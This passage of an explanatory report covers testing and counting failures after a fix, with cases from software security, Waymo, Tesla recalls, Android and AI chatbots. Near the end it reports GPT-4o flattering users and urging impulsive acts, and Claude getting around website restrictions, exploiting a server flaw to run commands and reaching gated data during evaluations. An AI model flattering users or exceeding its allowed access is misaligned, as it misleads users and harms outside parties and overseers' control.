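A tester can estimate the fix's coverage by multiplying the rate for each kind of variant by that kind's share of the failures before the fix, then adding the results. None of these rates measures coverage on its own, because the tester chose how many variants of each kind to include.

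Suppose the held-out group had 25 English questions about other medicines and 25 questions in other languages. The fix stopped the failure on 15 of the English questions and 3 of the others. Two services use the chatbot, one with mostly English-speaking users and one with many who write in other languages.

| Kind of question | Stopped in the test | Share of failures, first service | Share of failures, second service |
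|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, in English | 96% | 40% | 15% |
| Other medicines, in English | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Other languages | 12% | 10% | 60% |
| **Estimated coverage** | | **70%** | **37%** |

The fix and the test results are the same in both columns, but coverage at the second service is about half as high.

The weights are shares of failures, which can differ a lot from shares of use. If 30% of questions are in Spanish and the old chatbot failed twice as often in Spanish as in English, Spanish accounts for 46% of the failures. A developer can estimate these shares by grading a sample of real conversations from before the fix. Outsiders usually can't, so they should report a separate rate for each kind of variant without estimating overall coverage.

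### The record in software security

The best count of fixes that stopped the reported case but missed its variants comes from software security. Attackers study patches to find ways around them. Researchers at Google count zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available, and check how many are variants of previously reported flaws.

The first count below comes from Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), written for Project Zero, Google's security research team. The half-year count comes from Stone (2022), and the last count comes from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

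| Period | Zero-days detected in use | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The measure for 2021 is looser. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reported that only two of that year's 58 zero-days stood out as novel. The 2022 figure appears to be the latest yearly share of variants. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 but did not report how many were variants.

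The rise from 25% to 41% could be chance, given such small numbers. Google also suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants. More importantly, the percentages are shares of attacks, so they don't mean that 41% of patches failed. The table leaves out the many flaws that vendors fix and that never reappear. The figures do show that a large part of the known attacks could have been harder to carry out. Stone estimated that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first part of 2022.

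Some of the variants appeared because correct patches were later undone. Developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed one flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022. Testing for the flaw in every release after 2013 could have caught the mistake.

#### A patch that closed one path

A patch for a 2020 Windows flaw changed the trigger but left the underlying mechanism in place. The flaw was in a helper program that prints documents for older applications and has more privileges than a web browser. The browser could send the helper a message with instructions to copy data from one memory address to another. The helper didn't check those addresses, so an attacker who controlled the browser could overwrite the helper's memory.

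Attackers had already exploited this kind of copying through one type of message in 2019, and in 2020 they did it through another. Microsoft's June 2020 patch required messages to give the helper offsets, which are distances from a starting point, instead of memory addresses. But an attacker could choose an offset that led to the same forbidden memory location. Stone writes that the patch "just changed how an attacker would trigger the vulnerability". Microsoft received a working example of this attack in September. In January 2021 it released a fuller patch, which checks that every copy stays inside the message's own block of memory.

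The last patch checks the dangerous act itself, so it doesn't matter how the attacker describes the location. A tester could have found the gap in the June patch by asking for the same forbidden copy in the new format. Replaying the original attack would not have revealed the gap, because the helper no longer accepted messages in the old format.

Software patches still sometimes fix only part of a flaw. In July 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They used flaws that Microsoft's update that month had only "partially addressed", according to the company's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). The security company Rapid7 said one of the flaws appeared to let attackers bypass the July patch. Microsoft then issued a second set of updates.

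#### A fix for a whole mechanism

About half of the known exploitable bugs in Google's Chrome browser had been use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Rather than only patching each one, Google added a general protection called MiraclePtr, which it announced in 2022. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that none of the eight zero-days attackers used against Chrome in 2023 was a use-after-free error, the first such year on record. If half of the exploited bugs had still been of this kind, the chance of seeing none in eight would be 1 in 256.

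However, attackers had used nine zero-days against Chrome the year before, so the total barely fell. If the failure class is "attackers break into the browser", Google removed one way in and attackers used others. That still helps if the others are harder to exploit, but the browser would have passed every test in a suite of use-after-free errors.

The security figures don't apply directly to AI systems. Attackers search for variants on purpose, as do people trying to jailbreak a chatbot. A parent asking about ibuprofen isn't trying to get around anything, and will encounter a gap only as often as it comes up in ordinary use.

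### Ways to produce variants for AI systems

Writing the correct answer to every variant by hand is slow. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether two answers relate as they should. For example, rewording a question about a dose should not change the dose, and a heavier child should not get a smaller dose. The tester defines each relation once and can then apply it to thousands of questions.

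*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 such relations to three language models, including GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models broke the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. Many of the others arose because the automatic rewording had changed the meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends running such tests whenever the model, its instructions or its use changes, and tracking the failure rate.

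A chatbot can pass a rewording test by giving the same wrong answer every time, such as recommending an adult dose for a toddler no matter how the parent phrases the question. After an incident, the developer therefore also needs tests with known safe answers.

A behavioural checklist helps the tester think of more kinds of variant. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a grid whose rows are abilities the system needs, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are types of test. Filling in the grid shows which kinds of test are missing. When the researchers used it on commercial software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, Google's product failed 76.4% of simple negation tests, built from sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Language models have improved greatly since then, but the grid is still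 useful. In a user study, people who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

For cars, engineers can vary a failed scene in a simulator. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from 30 simulated failures of the driving software Autoware. Language models suggested changes to the other road users, the route or the weather, and fixed rules turned the suggestions into scenes the simulator could run. In the main comparison, 94 of 180 new scenes set off a failure alarm, but reviewers confirmed the original mechanism in only 65. Another 34 of the 180 were partial or borderline cases. So when a variant fails after a fix, as in the school-bus incidents after Waymo's update, the cause may be another mechanism rather than a failed repair.

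A language model given only the original scene and the type of failure did somewhat worse, with 53 confirmed scenes out of 180, though this difference could be due to chance. For six of the 30 failures, Cao and colleagues never got a variant that clearly kept the mechanism, even after five rounds.

### Failures nobody thought to test

Every variant, including a held-out one, starts with someone's idea of what could go wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A tester the previous autumn could have varied the bus, its lights and the street without trying that. It helps if the person who writes the held-out variants has not heard the builders' explanation of the cause, because knowing it would draw their attention away from other possible causes.

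Records of real failures can also suggest variants to test. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, point out that a standard test of braking behind another car varies only the two cars' speeds and leaves out roadworks, which make a crash much more likely. They used NHTSA's crash records to build 20 varied scenes, some with roadworks, and found failures of a simple driving program.

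Most of the crash records never influenced the tests. Of 2,295 crashes, the researchers dropped 384 because the description was redacted. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, since their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. That left 235, about a tenth of the total. A crash in which a car was reversing, for example, could not become a test.

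## Counting failures after a fix

Failures that nobody could test for before release can still happen in ordinary use, so the developer has to keep counting them after the fix goes out. The count helps show whether the failure still happens and, if so, whether it happens less often than before.

The NTSB documented a Waymo car that passed a loading school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after every affected car had the update. This case shows that the update didn't prevent every such failure, but not whether it made them less frequent. If the cars had passed 100 loading school buses a month before the update and one a month after it, there would still be an incident like this to report.

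### Rates and exposure

The second question requires a rate:

rate = number of failures / exposure.

Exposure is the number of opportunities to fail, counted in units such as miles, conversations or encounters with a stopped bus. The best unit is the one closest to the situation that triggers the failure. A robotaxi can drive all night without meeting a school bus, so if Waymo added more night service, its cars would pass fewer stopped buses per mile even with the same software.

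The counts of failures and exposure also have to cover the same places, period and kind of event. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the US (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Dividing Austin's violations by that national figure would understate the city's rate. "Thousands" could also mean 2,000 or 9,000, and the figure may include encounters with buses moving in traffic, which a car may pass legally.

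### When the count is zero

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent exposures and fails in each with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if the system never fails in *n* exposures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

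Before its patch, the chatbot in the earlier example gave 100 unsafe doses per million questions. Suppose a pharmacist checks 10,000 answers after the patch and finds no unsafe doses. The upper bound on the rate is 3/10,000, or 300 per million, which is three times the rate before the patch. An unpatched chatbot would pass the same check 37% of the time. To show that the rate is now below 10 per million, the pharmacist would need to check 300,000 answers and find no unsafe doses.

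A developer can replace the 3 with 4.6 for 99% confidence, or with 2.3 for 90%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for choosing the confidence level, which can matter in small early trials. At any level, the result is a limit, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, using 3/*n* to assign a frequency can make a side effect look more common than it is.

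*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for the side effect. The rule of three assumes they would have noticed every case. If the pharmacist recognises only half the unsafe answers, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Comparing two counts

In an invented example, a company records 20 incidents in the 9 weeks before a fix and 25 in the 35 weeks after it.

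| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 25 |
| Weeks | 9 | 35 |
| Incidents per week | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Incidents expected if the rate had not changed | 9 | 36 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that most of the incidents happened after the fix. But the weekly rate fell by 68%.

To check whether chance could explain the drop, suppose the rate never changed. Each incident then has a probability of *T*₂/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) of falling in the later period, where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the lengths of the earlier and later periods. Here that is 35/44, or about 80%. The number of later incidents follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 45 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Its mean is 36 and its standard deviation is 2.7, so the observed 25 is four standard deviations below the mean. The chance of 25 or fewer is about 1 in 4,000.

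The fix very probably helped, unless something else changed at the same time, but the failure still happened about five times every seven weeks.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The later rate is 0.32 times the earlier one. Dividing and multiplying this ratio by e^(1.96√(1/20 + 1/25)), which is 1.8, gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.58, or a fall of between 42% and 82%. If the company knows how many encounters or miles each period contained, it should use those for *T*₁ and *T*₂ instead of weeks.

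Small improvements take many failures to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a patch with 27% coverage at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 190 failures before the patch and 140 over an equal exposure afterwards. A fix with 90% coverage would be detectable with only about a dozen failures before it and one or two after. Developers shouldn't wait for enough cases to judge a narrow patch this way when the failure is rare and serious.

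The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. If one badly placed bus stop confuses every robotaxi that drives by, five incidents at that stop are closer to one independent event than to five.

### The majority of Waymo's incidents

As Claims Journal reported, most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA had identified by November 2026 came after Waymo's update, but the counts are confidential.

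By then, almost 51 weeks had passed since the update. Schools were closed for perhaps 15 of them, so the cars could have met many school buses in only about 35. The release that Waymo blamed had reached most of its fleet only about nine weeks before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted from that point, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update even if the weekly rate had not changed. The table shows how the weekly rate would have changed for different possible majorities of incidents after the update.

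| Share of incidents after the update | Change in the weekly rate |
|---|---|
| 51% | Down 73% |
| 60% | Down 61% |
| 70% | Down 40% |
| 80% | About the same |
| 90% | More than doubled |

NHTSA's statement is consistent with every row. It shows that the failure persisted, but the update could have prevented most of the passes or none of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of nine weeks. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked about incidents going back three years. If the agency's count also goes back that far, the earlier period was much longer than the later one, and a majority after the update would mean the weekly number rose. Even that wouldn't prove the software got worse, because Waymo had far fewer cars for most of those three years.

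The fleet also kept growing after the update. Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 cars, and by June 2026 NHTSA listed 3,871 with the same driving system, an increase of 26%. With that much growth, the weekly total would have stayed about the same even if each car had passed 20% fewer buses.

#### Austin's tickets

Austin's bus cameras allow a better comparison. They recorded 19 violations up to 14 November 2025, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the school district had issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March 2026, so only about six were for violations after 14 November.

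Five of the first 19 violations came during the 12 days Waymo spent installing the update, so the result depends on how one counts those days. The table assumes one ticket per violation and three weeks of school holidays between the update and early March.

| Treatment of the 12 days | Before | After | Chance of so few afterwards if the rate had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as before the fix | 19 in 13 weeks | 6 in 13 weeks | Under 1% |
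| Counted as after the fix | 14 in 11 weeks | 11 in 15 weeks | About 15% |
| Left out | 14 in 11 weeks | 6 in 13 weeks | About 3% |

Leaving them out is the most sensible choice, since nobody outside Waymo knows which cars had the new software on which day. Without them, the weekly number of violations fell by about 63%, but the counts are so small that the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to 86%.

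Part of the fall may also be luck. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad spell, and a more normal one tends to follow with or without a fix, an effect called regression to the mean. Waymo's engineers, for example, began their analysis because the rate of passes had risen. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing against a longer period before the fix, including the weeks before anyone noticed a rise.

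Waymo's statement that it has received no tickets since March is stronger evidence, if it is accurate. The period from April to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, no tickets in 20 weeks gives an upper bound of 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This bound covers only passes that lead to tickets, and software released since the November update may account for much of the drop.

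Most of the known violations in Austin came before the update, but most of those in NHTSA's count came after it. Both can be true if NHTSA's count includes passes in other cities, or passes that Waymo found in its own records and nobody ticketed.

### The data NHTSA wanted from Tesla

The same problem arises with the 20 crashes NHTSA found involving Teslas that had received the Autopilot remedy. Suppose such cars had crashed five times per 100 million Autopilot miles before the recall (an invented figure). Twenty crashes would mean the rate had doubled if the updated cars had driven 200 million miles on Autopilot, stayed the same if they had driven 400 million, and halved if they had driven 800 million.

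In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to tell these possibilities apart.

| What NHTSA asked for | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Monthly Autopilot miles from January 2021 until the recall | Gives the exposure for the earlier crash rate |
| Weekly Autopilot miles since the recall, with and without the remedy | Gives the exposure for updated cars and for those still waiting |
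| Date on which each car installed the remedy | Puts each crash and each mile in the right group |
| Counts of warnings to keep hands on the wheel | Reveals whether drivers received more warnings per mile |
| Predicted effectiveness of each part of the remedy | Gives investigators a figure to check against the results |
| Tesla's sources of information about crashes, and any changes to them | Separates a change in crashes from a change in reporting |
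| Time between the last warning and each crash | Distinguishes drivers who ignored a recent warning from drivers who had none |

Comparing cars with and without the remedy is especially useful because both groups drove in the same weeks, so they had similar weather and traffic. That might not hold when comparing 2024 with 2022. But owners who install an update at once may also be more careful drivers. The group without the remedy also shrank quickly, since nine in ten cars had it by the end of March 2024.

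Autopilot miles also matter because the new warnings could change how much people use Autopilot. If annoyed drivers used it half as often, Autopilot crashes might fall by half with no change in the rate per mile. That could still be a benefit, but investigators would need to compare those crashes with the ones the same people had while driving without Autopilot. NHTSA therefore also asked for miles driven with Autopilot off.

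Warnings are far more common than crashes, so a change in their number can be seen much sooner. But an increase could mean that the car was detecting more inattention or that drivers were paying less attention. Tesla also altered one of the attention checks after the recall, so a later decrease could mean that drivers had improved or that the check had become less strict.

The smaller the expected effect of a fix, the more crashes it takes to confirm it. If Tesla expected the remedy to prevent 10% of crashes, confirming this by the standard used above would take about 1,500 crashes before the recall and 1,350 over the same mileage after it. NHTSA's whole Autopilot investigation used 467. An effect that small would have to be judged by other means, such as tests of how drivers respond to the new alerts.

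### Changes in reporting

An incident is counted only if someone notices and records it, and publicity affects both. Austin's school district reviewed its bus videos because of the incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo violations.

The cameras had been recording since the start of the school year, so the district could count passes the same way before and after the publicity. If the district had relied on its bus drivers, it might have recorded no passes before the news and several afterwards, when drivers had begun to watch for Waymo's cars. Those figures would suggest that the update had caused the problem. NHTSA's count could have a similar bias, since Waymo had more reason to search its records for passes once the agency was asking about them.

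Later the bias can reverse. Suppose one in five people who receive a dangerous answer from a chatbot complain while the story is in the news, and one in fifty do so three months later. Complaints fall by 90% even if the chatbot is as dangerous as before. People may also stop complaining because the developer never replied, or because they now expect bad answers. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. Their guidance advises against using such reporting rates to assign frequencies to side effects, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

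A developer can avoid much of this by drawing a random sample of conversations every week and having people grade them by the same standard, regardless of what is in the news. For rare failures, the sample has to be very large, as the rule of three shows, or concentrate on the kinds of conversation where the failure is most likely. In the second case, the developer can weight the results by how common each kind is.

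A result affected by reporting bias can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Before Austin had its current bus cameras, the district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News. With the cameras, it records a little over 7,000. If the cameras catch a larger share of passes than the earlier method did, the true number fell by more than the recorded number.

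#### When the fix hides the failure

A fix can also remove the signal that alerted people to the failure, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did. Ordinary product changes can do the same. If the chatbot stops linking to its sources, a parent can no longer see that the dose came from a page about adults, and complaints may drop even though the chatbot still gives the same doses.

The developer should therefore use at least one measure that the fix doesn't affect. For the chatbot, a pharmacist could check the doses without seeing the links. Cameras on the school buses record a pass whether or not the car's software registers it.

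#### Separating one update from the next

AI developers rarely go a year after a fix without making other changes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the expected and actual crash reduction from each update outside the recall, which would help separate those updates' effects from the recall's.

It helps to record the exact software version with every failure and every unit of exposure, and to compare versions instead of dates. A gradual release makes this easier. If a company sends an update to its cars in random order, the cars that have it and those still waiting differ only by chance, and both drive under the same conditions. For a dangerous failure, though, the wait should be short, and it may end before there are enough failures to compare the two groups. Waymo's rollout lasted 12 days, and at Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, only two or three would occur in that time.

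## Deciding whether a fix is enough

Someone eventually has to decide from the counts whether to close the incident. NHTSA made that decision three times in 2026, each time after Tesla had changed its cars' software. The evidence that the changes helped is good in one case, suggestive in another and missing in the third. In two cases, the agency closed its inquiry largely because the harm was small.

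### A steering fault with a known mechanism

In spring 2023 Tesla began investigating complaints that some new Model 3 and Model Y cars had become hard to steer. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), excess voltage could damage parts of a circuit board in the power steering. If this happened while the car was moving, the power steering kept working until the car stopped. It could then fail and stay off when the driver started moving again. The driver could still steer, but with more effort.

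On 19 October 2023 Tesla began sending out software that prevents the excess voltage but can't repair a board that has already broken. NHTSA noted that some owners got their steering back by restarting the car, but the fault kept returning until someone replaced the steering rack.

By April 2026, 375,713 of the 376,241 recalled cars (99.9%) had the software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026). The agency closed its inquiry on 25 June. Complaints had dropped markedly after the update, and NHTSA will keep monitoring the remedy, according to 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026).

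Complaint counts are usually weak evidence. Warranty claims are a better measure of this fault, because a driver whose power steering fails needs a repair whether or not the fault is in the news. Tesla had 3,012 warranty claims that were or might be related to the fault, about 0.8% of the cars, while NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists only 128 owner reports. If there were no such claims for cars that had the software from the start, that would nearly prove the software works.

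The recall itself repaired very little, because 99% of the cars already had the software when Tesla filed the recall, 16 months after the software came out. Tesla filed it because a regulator outside the US had decided that the fault required a recall. In its *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004*, Tesla denies that the recall was a response to NHTSA's investigation, but Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA cited the recall when it closed the case.

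### Braking for no reason

In the braking inquiry, Teslas on cruise control or Autopilot slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at the problem.

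The updates would have looked like a failure to anyone who checked after two months, but NHTSA later observed that complaints had followed publicity, including news of its own inquiry. Complaints to the agency grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the inquiry opened on 16 February 2022, or about 32 a week. (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), written at the opening, gives 354.) By 4 May the total was 758, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla (2022), an increase of about 40 a week since the opening.

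Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The inquiry covered only cars from two model years, so a changing fleet explains little of this decline. Reporting habits alone could explain the fall to 2024 only if owners had become about 37 times less likely to complain. Some probably did give up, but a change that large seems hard to believe. Tesla has also released a great deal of other software since March 2022, and any of it could have contributed to the decline.

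The evidence that the harm was small is stronger. NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records, and found no collisions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one collision in 8,600 incidents, assuming someone would have reported a collision.

A rough calculation suggests why. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does nothing, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres. A driver half a second behind has 16 metres and, without braking, would hit the car a little over three seconds after it began to slow. Most drivers would brake by then, and the Tesla's own driver would usually have pressed the accelerator.

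NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, citing the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and the drop in reports. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also reports both reasons.

### Summon and six updates

Actually Smart Summon lets an owner move a Tesla around a parking lot from a phone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the feature reports 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, in millions of uses. Most of the incidents happened early in a session, when the person with the phone could not see all around the car. The cars hit gates, short posts and parked vehicles.

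Tesla released six updates during the inquiry. Four dealt with blocked cameras, after two cars with snow on their cameras hit parked vehicles. One improved the response to moving gates, after a car failed to yield to a gate arm. The last added a second source of object detection, which could help with a wider range of obstacles.

NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026 because incidents were few and minor. It gave no crash rate before or after any update. Goytia (2026), in *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*, writes that the agency found Tesla's software changes sufficient, but NHTSA didn't claim that in its closing summary. The reasons it gave for closing the case would apply equally well if all six updates had had no effect.

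| Inquiry | Cars | Evidence that the fix worked | Evidence that the harm was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 376,241 | Fewer complaints after an update that prevents the damage | Tesla knew of no crashes |
| Braking | 695,000 | Far fewer reports, though publicity affected them | No collisions in 25,900 incidents |
| Summon | 2,585,000 | No rates before and after the updates | No injuries in 97 crashes |

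The last cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the rule of three, 97 crashes without an injury are compatible with an injury in up to 3% of crashes. The low speed is a better reason to expect little harm, although a reversing car could still badly hurt a child behind it.

The harm is also small because of where the fault occurs. In a parking lot, software that fails to notice blocked cameras causes dents. NHTSA is still investigating a similar weakness in Full Self-Driving, which operates at road speeds, and one of the crashes in that investigation was fatal. A developer that closes the parking case should still share what it learned with the engineers who work on road driving.

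### Memory errors in Android

One of the best-documented fixes for a whole class of failures comes from ordinary software. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory it should not touch, such as memory past the end of a list, and attackers can use them to take over a phone. In the languages C and C++, programmers are largely responsible for avoiding these flaws. Google began writing new Android code in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause them.

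The number of memory-safety flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The drop in number matters more than the drop in share, because a share can also fall when other kinds of flaw become more common.

Google also found about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line in its Rust code than in its C and C++ code. This figure probably overstates the effect of the language itself, though even a hundredfold difference would be very large. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws, and different programmers may have written it.

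The Rust compiler checks the dangerous operation itself, so Google did not need to predict which picture or message an attacker would send. This protection is incomplete. A forum summary of *Rust in Android* mentions a memory-safety flaw in Rust code that Google caught shortly before release. Rust also doesn't stop faulty logic from making an app show one person's photos to another.

Google's adoption of Rust, a class-level fix, may have saved work, although such fixes have a reputation for being slow and expensive. Google had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C and C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

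### Conditions for a fix to generalise

Six conditions seem likely to help a fix work beyond the reported case. The table compares them across cases whose results are at least partly known, with Waymo's school bus update as a contrast.

| Condition | Steering | Android | Braking | Waymo's school bus update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes | Yes | Partly | One of several |
| Fix acts on the mechanism | Yes | Yes, in new code | Probably | Yes, on that one |
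| People can list the whole class | Yes | No | No | No |
| No adversary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stable conditions | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Continued measurement | Yes | Yes | Mainly complaints | Yes, mostly unpublished |
| Failures afterwards | Clear drop | Down by over three quarters | Very few reports | Continued, at an unknown rate |

Android's fix worked even though three of the conditions were not met. Attackers constantly search for flaws, programmers keep changing the code, and nobody could list every possible memory error. These conditions matter much more for a fix that recognises particular inputs. For example, Google's block on two liver questions could be enough only if somebody could list all such questions, but patients can word them in countless ways.

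A developer also has to know how much of the harm the known mechanism causes. In the steering case, one electrical fault seems to explain nearly all the relevant failures, whereas Waymo's cars passed school buses for more than one reason.

A developer may not always need to know why a fix works. Training on ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour in very different situations, although Anthropic could only partly explain why. But without an explanation, the developer has to rely entirely on tests and counts. Continuing to measure lets the developer see when a fix has stopped working.

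Four cases can't establish general rules, especially when their outcomes were already known. They are most useful for spotting when a planned fix lacks a condition it depends on.

### Correction and corrective action

In ISO 9000, a family of international quality management standards, a correction deals with a detected fault, while a corrective action removes the cause so that the fault doesn't happen again.

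Tesla's steering problem needed both replacement of broken steering racks, a correction, and new software, a corrective action. The software couldn't repair a rack that had already broken, and a new rack could have broken in the same way if the car still had the old software.

Deleting an insulting label or blocking a query is a correction. It becomes a problem when the developer records it as a corrective action and stops looking for the cause. ISO 9001, the standard that companies can be certified against, requires them to check whether similar faults exist or could occur and to review whether the action worked. The response must be proportionate to the fault's effects, so not every typing error needs an expensive investigation.

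For the chatbot that gave a toddler's parent an adult dose, the whole process might look like this:

1. **Containment with an end date.** The developer switches off all answers about medicines and names a manager who must review the decision within 30 days.
2. **Diagnosis.** Engineers replay the conversation, define the class as unsafe doses and list the mechanisms that could produce them.
3. **Class-level fix.** The chatbot takes doses from a table that pharmacists have checked.
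4. **Verification.** Testers who did not build the fix try new variants, and pharmacists grade a sample of real answers after release.
5. **Closure.** The manager compares the results with a limit set in advance, then closes the case or sends it back to diagnosis.

When the block reaches its end date, the manager should have to decide whether to keep it, and it should stay on until they do. If the engineers have found nothing after 30 days, the manager can renew the block, but has to give a reason and look at how many harmless questions it stopped. A block with no end date gets no such review and easily becomes permanent.

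Temporary measures can work better when they end on a condition rather than a date. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned teams after the incidents, and each team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old work. The condition should concern the results of a fix, not just whether it is ready. Waymo lifted its summer limit on freeway driving once new software was ready, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

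Diagnosis can also take more than one attempt. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found no others as severe.

### Rollback and suspension

A developer that doesn't yet understand a failure can withdraw the whole version or capability involved, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did.

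On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring an earlier version three days after the release.

A rollback removes everything the update introduced, including mechanisms that nobody has found, but it can only restore the old failure rate. Suppose the earlier version had encouraged a harmful plan in 2% of the conversations where a user described one, and the update raised this to 8%. Rolling back would prevent 75% of the failures and return the rate to 2%. Users would also lose anything the update had improved.

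OpenAI then had to address the cause, which it said was giving too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings during training (The Decoder, 2025). Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) lists the planned changes, which included new training techniques and more testing by users before release. If OpenAI had only restored the old model, the next update trained on the same ratings could have produced the same behaviour.

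Rollback requires an acceptable earlier version. Microsoft had none for Bing Chat in February 2023, because the first widely released version had the problem.

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

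The suspension should prevent almost all such harm to outside websites during those evaluations, whatever the reason for Claude's behaviour. But it doesn't change the model, which could still try to get around a restriction wherever it has web access. Some of the cases arose outside the evaluations, in Anthropic's internal use.

The measure looks broad for incidents with so little impact, but the website owners had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests, and the company can run many evaluations on copies of websites. However, a model may behave differently on a copy, so Anthropic could miss the behaviour it needs to study.

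### When a narrow patch is enough

Stopping at a narrow patch is reasonable when the remaining harm is small compared with the cost of preventing it. The yearly harm a wider fix would prevent is roughly the number of failures that would still happen each year, multiplied by the average harm per failure and the share of those failures the wider fix would prevent.

If the average Summon crash caused $2,000 of damage (an invented figure), all 97 would have cost $194,000, which might pay for one engineer for a year. Even if many crashes went unreported, Tesla could reasonably work on more dangerous problems instead.

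The same calculation gives a different answer for the chatbot. It still gave 730 unsafe doses a day after its narrow patch. If only one in 10,000 put a child in hospital, that would be about 27 children a year. A dose table that prevented 90% of these cases would keep about 24 children a year out of hospital.

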